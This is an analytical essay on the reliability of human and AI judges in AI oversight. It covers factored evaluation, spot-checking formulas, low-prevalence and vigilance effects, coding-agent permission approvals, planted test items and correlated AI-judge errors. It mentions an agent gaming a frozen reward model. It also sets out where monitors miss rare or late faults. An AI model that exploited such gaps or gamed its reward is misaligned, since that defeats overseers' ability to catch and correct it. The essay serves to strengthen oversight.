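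An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from quotations and smaller claims, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

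Judges who saw only the main claim guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. With arguments in two layers, the best way of combining the estimates classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69 percent). It accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, so 69 percent is probably too high. Under another setting, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, which made the results sensitive to how the researchers combined the estimates.

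Many errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations included "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made the activists sound like teenagers. The full review showed that they were adults, but the evidence was too scattered to fit in a short quotation. In other cases, judges didn't notice that a step lacked evidence it needed, which contributed to eight of the nine mistaken acceptances in Ought's detailed analysis. Six of the twelve mistaken rejections involved ambiguous or indirect evidence, such as a paragraph that conveys admiration for a film without stating it.

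The experiment had no group of judges who saw the whole argument, so it can't show how much the missing context reduced accuracy. It also didn't make the judges stateless. Ought hid the rest of the argument, which took away useful information, but anyone who judged several steps could still get tired or change their standards between them. Larger arguments might recover some of the context, as Ought hoped, but they would also add steps that can fail.

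Software projects face a similar problem when they split programming into small pieces done by many people. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* describes how workers take over partly finished code and continue or revise it according to their own plans. A fresh evaluator might also overturn a sensible earlier decision because she doesn't know the reason for it.

### The case for an evaluator who learns

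A serious disadvantage of a constant evaluator is that an agent can keep exploiting the same weakness. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an agent learned an Atari game from a reward model that no longer received feedback. Its score from the reward model rose while its score in the game collapsed. They recommend continuing to collect feedback because a person can notice the trick and penalize it. A person who couldn't remember the trick would have to discover it again each time.

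People's feedback also often depends on what the agent currently does, according to research cited by Leike and colleagues. A user might praise a clumsy summary from an agent that has just started learning, then criticize the same summary a month later, when the agent usually does better. These verdicts contradict each other if a reward model treats them as descriptions of the summary alone, but they are consistent if they compare the summary with the agent's usual work. The COACH algorithm trains agents on this kind of comparative feedback. The change in the judge is useful here, provided the training method interprets it correctly.

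Recursive reward modeling probably needs the user to do some learning of this kind, because the tasks at higher levels are new to her as well. An assistant that explains a statistical method changes her state, which should help her judge the next paper better. Carroll and colleagues likewise count education as a case where influencing people may be the whole point of an AI system.

The inductive argument could allow for this by dropping the requirement that the user stay the same and requiring only that she and her assistant keep *a* below some fixed value less than 1 at every level. She could then learn, tire and revise her standards within that limit. To use the argument, a developer would need evidence that the limit still holds at the highest level, where nobody can easily check her verdicts and she has had the most time to come to trust her assistants.

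## Spot-checking: what happens when the checker mostly sees acceptable work

Spot-checking is less demanding for an overseer than debate or recursive reward modeling. She inspects a random sample of an AI system's outputs, and her chance of finding a fault is simple to calculate. But the calculation depends on her chance of recognizing a bad output when she looks at one, which can fall when nearly everything she sees is acceptable.

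### What a random sample catches

Suppose a batch of work contains n bad outputs. The developer sends each output to a checker with probability q, and she recognizes a bad one with probability d. She therefore catches any particular bad output with probability qd, and catches at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

With 50 bad outputs and a 5 percent sample, the chance of catching at least one bad output is 90 percent if d, the probability that the checker recognizes a bad output in the sample, is 0.9. It falls to 78 percent if d is 0.6 and 53 percent if d is 0.3. Even a perfect checker reaches only 92 percent, because about one sample in thirteen contains none of the 50.

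Spot-checking works best against faults that a system repeats. If the batch contains a single bad output, a checker with a d of 0.9 has a 4.5 percent chance of catching it, which is too low if that output deletes a company's records.

An AI system can't predict which outputs the checker will read if they are chosen at random, so the formula holds however the bad outputs are spread through the batch. But random selection doesn't help her judge each output more accurately, and it gives her a sample as monotonous as the batch itself. If the batch contains 10,000 outputs, she reads about 500, of which two or three are bad.

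The formula also assumes that d is the same for every look. Suppose d is 0.9 on half of the checker's days and 0.3 on the other half. Her average is 0.6, but if she checks the whole batch on one day, her chance of catching something is the average of 90 and 53 percent, or about 72 percent instead of 78. The gap matters more when there are more bad outputs to find. With 200 of them, a steady checker would miss them all 0.2 percent of the time, and the variable one 2.4 percent of the time. This loss occurs because her state lasts through the batch. If it changed at random from one output to the next, the variation would not lower her chance of catching something.

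A clean record is also hard to interpret. If a perfect checker reads 500 outputs and finds no faults, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.6 percent of outputs are bad. If d is 0.3, the developer can be equally confident only that the fault rate is below about 2 percent. A developer who doesn't know d can't tell whether a clean record reflects excellent work or inattentive checking.

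### People miss more when there is less to find

Psychologists call the share of items that contain a target the target's prevalence. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported that people searching pictures somewhat like airport X-rays missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. If an AI output checker's miss rate rose by the same amount, d would fall from 0.93 to 0.70. With a 5 percent sample, her chance of catching at least one of 50 bad outputs would then fall from 91 to 83 percent.

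The direction of the effect is well established, at least in visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The paper's estimate of the average shift is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals mainly published striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

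A stateless judge could show part of this effect. If a developer writes "about 1 percent of these reports are faulty" at the top of every query, a judge with no memory might become more cautious about objecting. But people also learn the rate from what they have just seen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report targets in the search that followed, where targets were rare. If a checker learns this way, the recent fault rate is part of her state, and her verdict on a borderline report depends on how many bad ones came before it.

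### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that people demand more evidence before they call an item bad. This can be reasonable. Take a judge with a d′ of 2, as in the earlier signal detection example, and suppose one item in a hundred is bad. If she wants to make as few errors as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, she should set her cutoff so high that she catches only about 10 percent of the bad items. A cutoff halfway between the averages for good and bad items is right only if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. An overseer may well think a miss is that harmful, but the habit of doubting rare events comes from ordinary life, where it usually serves people well.

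Feedback makes the shift larger. When problems are rare and people learn after every item whether they were right, the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Overseers rarely get such feedback, and without it the effect can shrink or reverse. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people categorized items without feedback and, as one category became rarer, began to include milder cases in it. An overseer of a steadily improving AI system might likewise start objecting to trivial faults. In searches for road hazards and for cancerous blood cells, removing feedback eliminated the usual shift but did not reliably reverse it.

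A second explanation is that people stop looking too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked directly at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed. When targets are rare, searchers inspect less of each picture. A checker who stops early in a long report may never reach the page with the fault.

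People may also see the target but press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults look for tools among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
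| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed many of the tools they "missed" but had got used to answering no and did so too quickly. The correction key clearly helped people recover many targets, but it may not have removed the effect of prevalence altogether. Misses still rose from 4 to 10 percent, and ten people are too few to show that this rise was only chance. These volunteers received no feedback, so the low-prevalence effect can occur without it. They also answered in under three seconds on average. A person who takes ten minutes to read a report is unlikely to approve it by reflex, though someone clicking through one-line requests might.

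The newest explanation is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and after one in four searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, prevalence explained little of the remaining difference in misses. The study relied on people's own reports of their attention and could not randomly assign mind wandering, so the link may not be causal. Even in the low-prevalence condition, 10% of the pictures contained a target, which is frequent compared with the faults an overseer of a good AI system would see.

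These explanations matter to a developer because they call for different responses. A second look should help a checker who answers too quickly or stops too soon, but it won't help much if she has seen the problem and decided it isn't serious enough to report.

### Professional searchers

Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers still made up about 1 percent of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30 percent. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed an average of 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15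 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the second, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have shrunk the measured difference between the settings. That seems plausible, but a radiologist who knows she is being tested may also look harder. A cleaner design would need either a clinic where half the patients have cancer or a laboratory study in which experts read thousands of healthy cases.

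In a well-known 2003 radiology study, David Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory and found no significant change in how accurately readers detected disease. Their measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, reflects how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases across all possible cutoffs, so it can stay constant while readers miss more disease at the cutoff they use. Evans and colleagues note that a 2008 reanalysis found the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. The null result therefore fits the meta-analysis, which found a change in standards without a loss of ability.

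Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among the people affected and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

The rarity of each kind of fault may matter as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of that gap may reflect inexperience, since players had hardly ever seen the rarest items, but the result would be the same for an overseer. Even if one AI-written report in twenty has some flaw, the most dangerous kind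 might appear only once in several thousand reports, and she could stay alert to the common flaws while missing that one.

### Long watches

Research on rare signals began with the problem of sustained attention. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched or listened for occasional signals over a long session. They detected fewer as time went on, with a clear decline after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Mackworth found that feedback, a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

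Researchers still disagree about what declines. Early experiments by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory suggested that watchers became less willing to report a doubtful signal, while other experiments from the same year suggested that they became worse at telling signals from the background. Some researchers proposed that standards shift when events come slowly and sensitivity falls when they come fast. Klein and Feltmate take seriously the possibility that people aren't watching for part of the session. Someone who looks away for five minutes reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which in the averages looks like a stricter standard combined with poorer sensitivity. In spot-checking, this would mean that d is near its normal value for most outputs and zero for a run of them. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause of the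 decline as a central open question.

In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched rows of six disks and reported when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. These targets appeared in between 2 and 36 percent of rows. As the session went on, people became more reluctant to report a target, especially when targets were rare, but they remained just as able to recognize one.

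Signals in these experiments usually vanish within moments, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. The vigilance decrement is therefore a better guide to how well someone monitors an AI agent's actions as they scroll past than to how well someone checks finished reports.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

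The best evidence about people overseeing AI systems comes from coding agents, which run commands and change files on a user's computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before each risky action, so q is 1 and how well the checking works depends entirely on d.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its agent Claude Code accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates don't show that users are careless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

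Measuring d requires a request that the user ought to refuse. For the August 2026 announcement, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. A spot-checker who reviewed 5 percent of outputs and recognized faults at the average rate of 13.6 percent would have a 29 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 bad outputs.

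Developers protecting their own files would probably do better than these testers, who worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm anything they owned. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers met the dangerous command late in a session, or whether its timing was random. People who reach their fiftieth prompt quickly may have been clicking without reading from the start. The company also published the result to support replacing most prompts in its product with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, even if the true figure were three times 13.6 percent, people would approve most dangerous commands.

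Even careful readers can't judge some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the script can contain any code, so d is low even for a rested user reading the first request of the day.

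Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of their Claude Code sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but the figures don't show whether users stopped the actions that mattered. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual, and some may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

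Reviewers of finished code also become more approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

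Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to less careful inspection. But reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer problems, however closely they read. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so some or all of the change could be a sensible response to better code. A related study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), finds that the rise in approval persists after accounting for the size of each change, but suggests that the rise may be too small to show up in simple measures of comment wording. Even late in the study, reviewers approved far fewer code changes than the 97 percent of permission prompts that Claude Code users accept. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but people seem more willing to object when judging a substantial piece of work than when answering a stream of one-line requests.

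### When more checking catches less

If checkers miss a lot, a developer might have them check more. Detection depends on qd, the fraction of work checked (q) times the chance that a checker notices a problem in it (d), so doubling the sample helps only if d falls by less than half.

Suppose a checker has a fixed working day, so that a larger sample leaves less time for each output. Let d start at 0.9 for a tiny sample and fall by 6 percentage points for every extra percentage point of the work she has to check:

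d = 0.9 − 6q

The product q(0.9 − 6q) is largest when q is 0.9/12, or 7.5 percent. The chance of catching at least one of 50 bad outputs is as follows.

| Share checked (q) | Chance of recognizing a bad output (d) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.75 | 61% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 78% |
| 7.5% | 0.45 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 78% |
| 12.5% | 0.15 | 61% |

Checking 10 percent of the work is no better than checking 5 percent and takes twice as many checks. Whenever d falls in a straight line as the checking rate rises, the best rate is the one at which d is half its starting value, so a developer who keeps checkers at their sharpest will check too little.

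This optimum exists only because d keeps falling towards zero. If d levels off above zero, very heavy checking can do better. A person who checks every output but recognizes only 5 percent of the bad ones has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of the 50. A perfect checker with a 5 percent sample has the same chance, but the first person has to check 20 times as many outputs.

It also matters whether d depends on the whole day's load or only on how many outputs the checker has already seen. In the second case, adding outputs to the end of a random sample doesn't affect how well she checks the earlier ones. If she recognizes 17 percent of bad items among the first 50 and 5 percent among the next 50, the second batch adds about 30 percent to her expected catch, which is little for the time it takes.

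When a program selects what the reviewer sees, checking more items can do harm even if tiredness builds up one item at a time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a guard that gives each action of a coding agent a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The reviewer is perfect for the first C actions, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each additional action until reliability reaches 20 percent. With C at 25, the best threshold sent 64 percent of actions to the reviewer and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57 percent through, because harmless actions used up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrived. A random sample doesn't have this problem, because its average mix of good and bad items stays the same however large it is.

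No people took part in Turan's study. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan states that the result follows from it. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 deliberately difficult actions as needing approval or blocking, so the model leaves out the effect of rare targets. Turan also had a language model label the actions as three simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict, and their labels agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. If human reviewers differ as much, d has no single value even without fatigue, because people disagree about which outputs are bad.

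When experts read finished work at their own pace, existing evidence suggests that a larger sample still catches more. The English screening experts' estimated chance of detecting a cancer fell by about 8 percent over 200 mammograms, far less than the 50 percent that would cancel out a doubled sample. Permission prompts come closer to the point where a larger sample stops helping. The testers' refusal rate fell by about 70 percent within a session, and real users can also turn the prompts off, which the formulas leave out. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and for those sessions both q and d are zero.

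## Ways to restore independence or to model the judge's state

Developers can deal with a judge whose answers change over time by measuring the change, spreading its effects over many items, stopping it from building up, correcting it against known examples, or predicting it and planning around it. They can also replace the person with an AI judge and clear its memory after every query. Each remedy works on only some kinds of state, and several also remove what a judge usefully learns.

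### Hidden repeats

Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, found that biases such as anchoring could affect the vast majority of the crowdsourcing studies they reviewed, but that researchers rarely assessed or reported them.

A judge's verdicts alone can't show whether her standard has moved, because the later items may differ from the earlier ones. One solution is to show her some of the earlier items again without telling her. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) did this in a study of the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in research papers on language technology. Two annotators labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure. They worked through two batches of 500 on different days, each in a separate random order. In each batch, 40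 of the early items came back later under new identifiers.

One annotator gave 61 of the 80 repeated items the same label both times, and the other did so for 67. The first annotator switched to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the second switched to it twice and never away from it. Judging by the repeats alone, neither annotator had become clearly stricter or more lenient.

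But the second annotator called 5.6 percent of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second. The rate was flat within each batch. The repeats couldn't detect the change between batches because each one appeared in the same batch as its original. To detect a change from one day to the next, a developer has to include old items in the new session.

Even then, 80 repeats would be too few, because a rise of 4.4 points changes only three or four labels in 80. If labels flip as often as the first annotator's did, it takes about 350 repeats to detect a shift of that size four times out of five. The rise could also be chance, since a difference that large would occur about one time in twenty if the standard hadn't changed. Another possible cause is that the research team, which included both annotators, had analyzed the first batch before the annotators labeled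 the second.

Repeats added only 8 percent to each annotator's work in this study, and they suit any protocol that uses the same judge many times. In recursive reward modeling, a developer could mix some level-one outputs into the work at level three to see whether the user still judges them the same way. The main weakness is that a judge may remember an item and copy her old verdict, which makes her look more consistent than she is. An expert may well recognize a detailed report weeks later.

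### A different order for each judge

Because the translation raters all worked in the same order, averaging the scores of 15 raters removed only a third of the order effect. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order. The same translation would then follow a weak one for some raters and a strong one for others, so the carry-over would become independent noise. In their data, a high-scoring or low-scoring predecessor moved a single rater's score by about 0.09 standard deviations up or down. If all of that was bias, averaging 15 raters with different orders would have reduced it to about 0.02. They didn't test the recommendation, but it rests on standard statistics.

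Random order also protects comparisons between AI systems. If a judge becomes stricter halfway through, the change affects each system's outputs about equally, so the developer can still tell which did better. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that drift affects absolute rates more. A debate protocol that compares the share of yes answers with a prediction needs an accurate absolute rate, so shuffling helps it less.

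Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the largest test of changing the order, the CO-OPS trial, found no benefit. The trial, which is the source of the English screening data, covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centers, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, working in opposite orders in randomly chosen batches and in the same order, as usual, in the rest. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, predicted that opposite orders would reveal more cancers because each expert would be at their best for different women.

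The most likely reason is that the experts' ability to find cancer barely fell during a session, so there was little decline to spread. Most centers also let the second expert see the first one's decision, which makes the two verdicts less independent regardless of order.

Shuffling takes almost no effort, so developers should use it whenever they collect verdicts in batches, as in spot-checking or within one level of reward modeling. It also stops an AI system from choosing what the judge reads just before its own work. But developers can't shuffle questions when each one depends on the previous answer. They also can't mix new outputs from different levels of recursive reward modeling, because the second agent's outputs don't exist until the user has trained the first agent.

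### One query per judge

The surest way to stop one verdict from affecting the next is to ask each person only once. Each verdict then requires a new person, so the verdict counts given in earlier sections are also the numbers of people those methods would need.

| Use | People needed |
|---|---|
| Debate in which the judge checks a single step | 1 per debate |
| Li and colleagues' debate protocol, if judges never err | 293 per claim |
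| The same protocol, if judges wrongly object to 1% of sound claims | About 1,500 per claim |
| Spot-checking 5% of 10,000 outputs | 500 per batch |
| The looser version of the stochastic debate protocol | About 8,700 per dispute |
| Collecting 20,000 examples of how to split up questions | 20,000 |

A crowdsourcing company can easily supply 500 people for a task that anyone can do. But if only 20 people understand the subject, single-step debate is the only realistic option in the table, and even then the developer runs out of judges after 20 debates.

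Experts also need time to prepare. Suppose each needs two hours to learn the background and then ten minutes per verdict. Five hundred experts who answer once each will spend about 1,080 hours in total, while 20 experts who share the same 500 verdicts will spend about 120. Every verdict from the larger group will also come from someone new to the task.

Asking each person a few questions keeps most of the benefit of asking each person only one. If two verdicts from the same session have a correlation of 0.05, and verdicts from different people are independent, ten verdicts from each of 73 people estimate an average about as precisely as one verdict from each of 500 people.

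Breaks limit the effects that build up within a session. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) analyzed four years of records from seven experts at one English center, covering more than 170,000 cases. After a break of over an hour, the recall rate was 2.3 percent higher in the first ten cases than in the next ten. This may be because the experts read suspicious cases first, as radiologists in Norway sometimes did. If instead their standard changed that fast, no practical schedule of breaks would keep it constant. A developer could still make every session the same length and shuffle the items, so that each AI system gets the same mix of early and late verdicts.

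The evidence for rotating judges between subjects is indirect. The umpires' calls suggest rotation may remove brief carry-over from one case to the next. Rotation won't restore a standard that has changed over months, and a judge who keeps changing subjects has less chance to become good at any of them.

### Reference items

Reference items are items whose right answer the developer already knows. In the translation task that Mathur and colleagues studied, each set of 100 items contained 70 machine translations, 10 translations by a human expert, 10 deliberately damaged copies and 10 repeats. The organizers used the last three groups to reject careless workers, so 30% of the work went into checking the workers.

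Developers could also use reference items to follow a careful judge whose standard moves. If they know how often she objects to bad items (her detection rate) and to good ones (her false alarm rate), they can estimate the true share of bad items:

true share = (share she objects to − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge objects to 10 percent of outputs in the morning, when she catches 70 percent of bad reference items and wrongly objects to 2 percent of good ones. From these rates, we can estimate that 11.8 percent of the outputs are bad. In the afternoon she objects to only 8 percent of outputs, but she now catches 60 percent of bad reference items and wrongly objects to 1 percent of good ones, so the estimate is 11.9 percent. She objects less often because her judging has changed, while the outputs are about as good as before.

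The developer can use this calculation to correct totals, but not to identify which of the judge's verdicts were wrong. It also requires many reference items. With 100 good ones, an estimated false alarm rate of 2 percent has a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the change in the example.

The judge can also recalibrate before each session by reviewing a few reference items with agreed verdicts. This may move her back towards her old standard, but there is little evidence on how long the effect lasts.

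### Planted failures

Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon, so many airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats more frequent, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. Many airports follow a European Union rule under which screeners who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test. A developer could likewise add outputs it knows are faulty to a checker's sample, to counter the tendency to miss rare faults.

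The best evidence that planting raises detection comes from students searching for letters. In an experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.0 percent of the targets in an ordinary block of 150 searches, and 75.6 percent of the unplanted targets in a block that also contained 50 planted ones. False alarms didn't increase significantly. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at letters resembling whichever target, T or O, the researchers had planted more often, but didn't inspect more letters before giving up. Another experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

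Planting targets helps people find only the kinds of target that were planted. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two targets for some students, who got no better at finding the other. An overseer who repeatedly sees planted reports with invented citations may get better at spotting those but still miss a new kind of fault.

Planted items also take time away from real ones. They made up a quarter of the searches in the eye-tracking experiment. If a checker who would otherwise read 5 percent of an AI system's outputs spends a quarter of her time on planted reports, she reads only 3.75 percent. With 50 bad outputs in the batch, her chance of catching at least one falls from 82 to 76 percent, even though she now recognizes more of the faults she sees. At these detection rates, planting improves that chance only if it takes less than about a tenth of her time. Planting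 could help an overseer more than it helped the searchers in the experiment, because a fifth of their ordinary searches contained a target and AI faults may be much rarer. Planting also lets a developer measure how often she recognizes a fault, which the developer needs to know to interpret a clean record.

That measurement depends on how realistic the planted items are. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from one airport. They estimated that 34 percent of such images either contained visible editing errors or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The airport's screeners caught 88 percent of planted threats. If they caught all the flawed ones, they caught only 82 percent of the rest. A checker could also recognize a planted AI report, for example because an older model wrote it, and she would then look more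 alert than she is.

### Predicting when the judge will be unreliable

In learning to defer, a machine learning system decides whether to answer a question itself or pass it to a human expert. It defers if it estimates that the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right. Most such systems treat the expert's accuracy as fixed, but Mou and colleagues let it change over time. One version of their method learns a separate rule for each position in a session. Another uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step and also takes as input whether the expert got the most recent deferred question right.

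Mou and colleagues tested the method on sorting small images, with three simulated experts. Each expert's chance of being right at a given position followed the smoothed record of a real crowdworker. The recurrent version raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 percent with the first expert, from 91.5 to 93.7 with the second and from 93.9 to 94.8 with the third. When they replayed the three workers' real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

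The researchers had chosen these workers because the workers' accuracy changed sharply during a session, so the gain for a typical worker would be smaller. The method helps only if the expert is sometimes more accurate than the system and sometimes less. In a test with chest X-rays, the researchers had to exaggerate the simulated radiologist's changes in accuracy, because realistic changes were too small to affect when the system should defer to the radiologist.

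Most of the improvement came from learning when each expert usually got worse. Removing all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it never added more than about 0.6 points. If judges tire in a regular pattern, a well-planned timetable may therefore provide most of the benefit.

This method is hard to apply to oversight because it has to learn from questions with known answers. It also makes more decisions itself when the expert seems unreliable, and Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight if the model is wrong. Used in oversight, the method would give the supervised AI more power whenever its overseer got tired. Holding a difficult query until the next morning or sending it to another person would be safer. Mou and colleagues suggest extending their method to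 several experts, so that each case goes to whoever is currently most reliable.

A developer could give a reward model similar information by recording each verdict's position in the session and the time since the judge's last break. The reward model would take both as inputs during training, and the developer would then have it predict what the judge would say when fresh. The developer would need to shuffle the items, because otherwise the reward model can't separate the effect of the judge's tiredness from the effect of a change in the items.

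### AI judges that start afresh

If the developer clears an AI judge's context after each query, the judge is stateless, so the 8,700 answers per dispute in the stochastic debate protocol would be easy to collect. But they would measure how often that model outputs yes, and the protocol depends on how often people would answer yes.

Asking the model again also does little to correct its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries by sampling one model several times and taking the majority verdict. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the jurors' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time alone, 47.5 percent as a jury of three and 48.2 percent as a jury of five. The model makes systematic errors, giving certain wrong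 answers almost every time.

Combining different models helps but doesn't make their errors independent. Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries did worse than independent errors would predict, and three other studies support this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong at once on 5.1 percent of items, which would almost never happen if they erred independently. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges still shared errors after changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training.

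| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, sampled five times | 0.94–0.97 | About 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, sampled five times | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Nine judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations, *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Ten judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | About 0.2 | 3.5 |

The values for the two repeated models come from applying the formula for shared state to the correlations Yang and colleagues measured. The panels judged different material, so the table doesn't show which design is best. A panel can be useful despite correlated errors, and the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members.

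People's errors are correlated too, partly because some questions are hard for everyone, so AI panels may be no worse than human ones. But an AI judge may share blind spots with the system it supervises, especially if both come from the same model family.

Clearing the context doesn't remove order effects within a query either. One of the better judges in the study by Yang and colleagues changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. A developer can reduce this bias by asking for a verdict in both orders, which is easy with a model that doesn't remember the first comparison.

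AI judges are most useful where a protocol needs many answers to a kind of question that people have already shown they can judge, such as whether a small factual claim at the end of a debate is true. Measuring how often the AI judge is wrong still requires human verdicts. The people who give them have state, so their verdicts need the shuffling and repeats described above.

### What is lost when a judge can't learn

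Using each person only once, or clearing a model's context, removes tiredness and anchoring but also useful learning. The judges on the university debating team, for example, could not have developed their methods of catching GPT-4 if each had judged only once.

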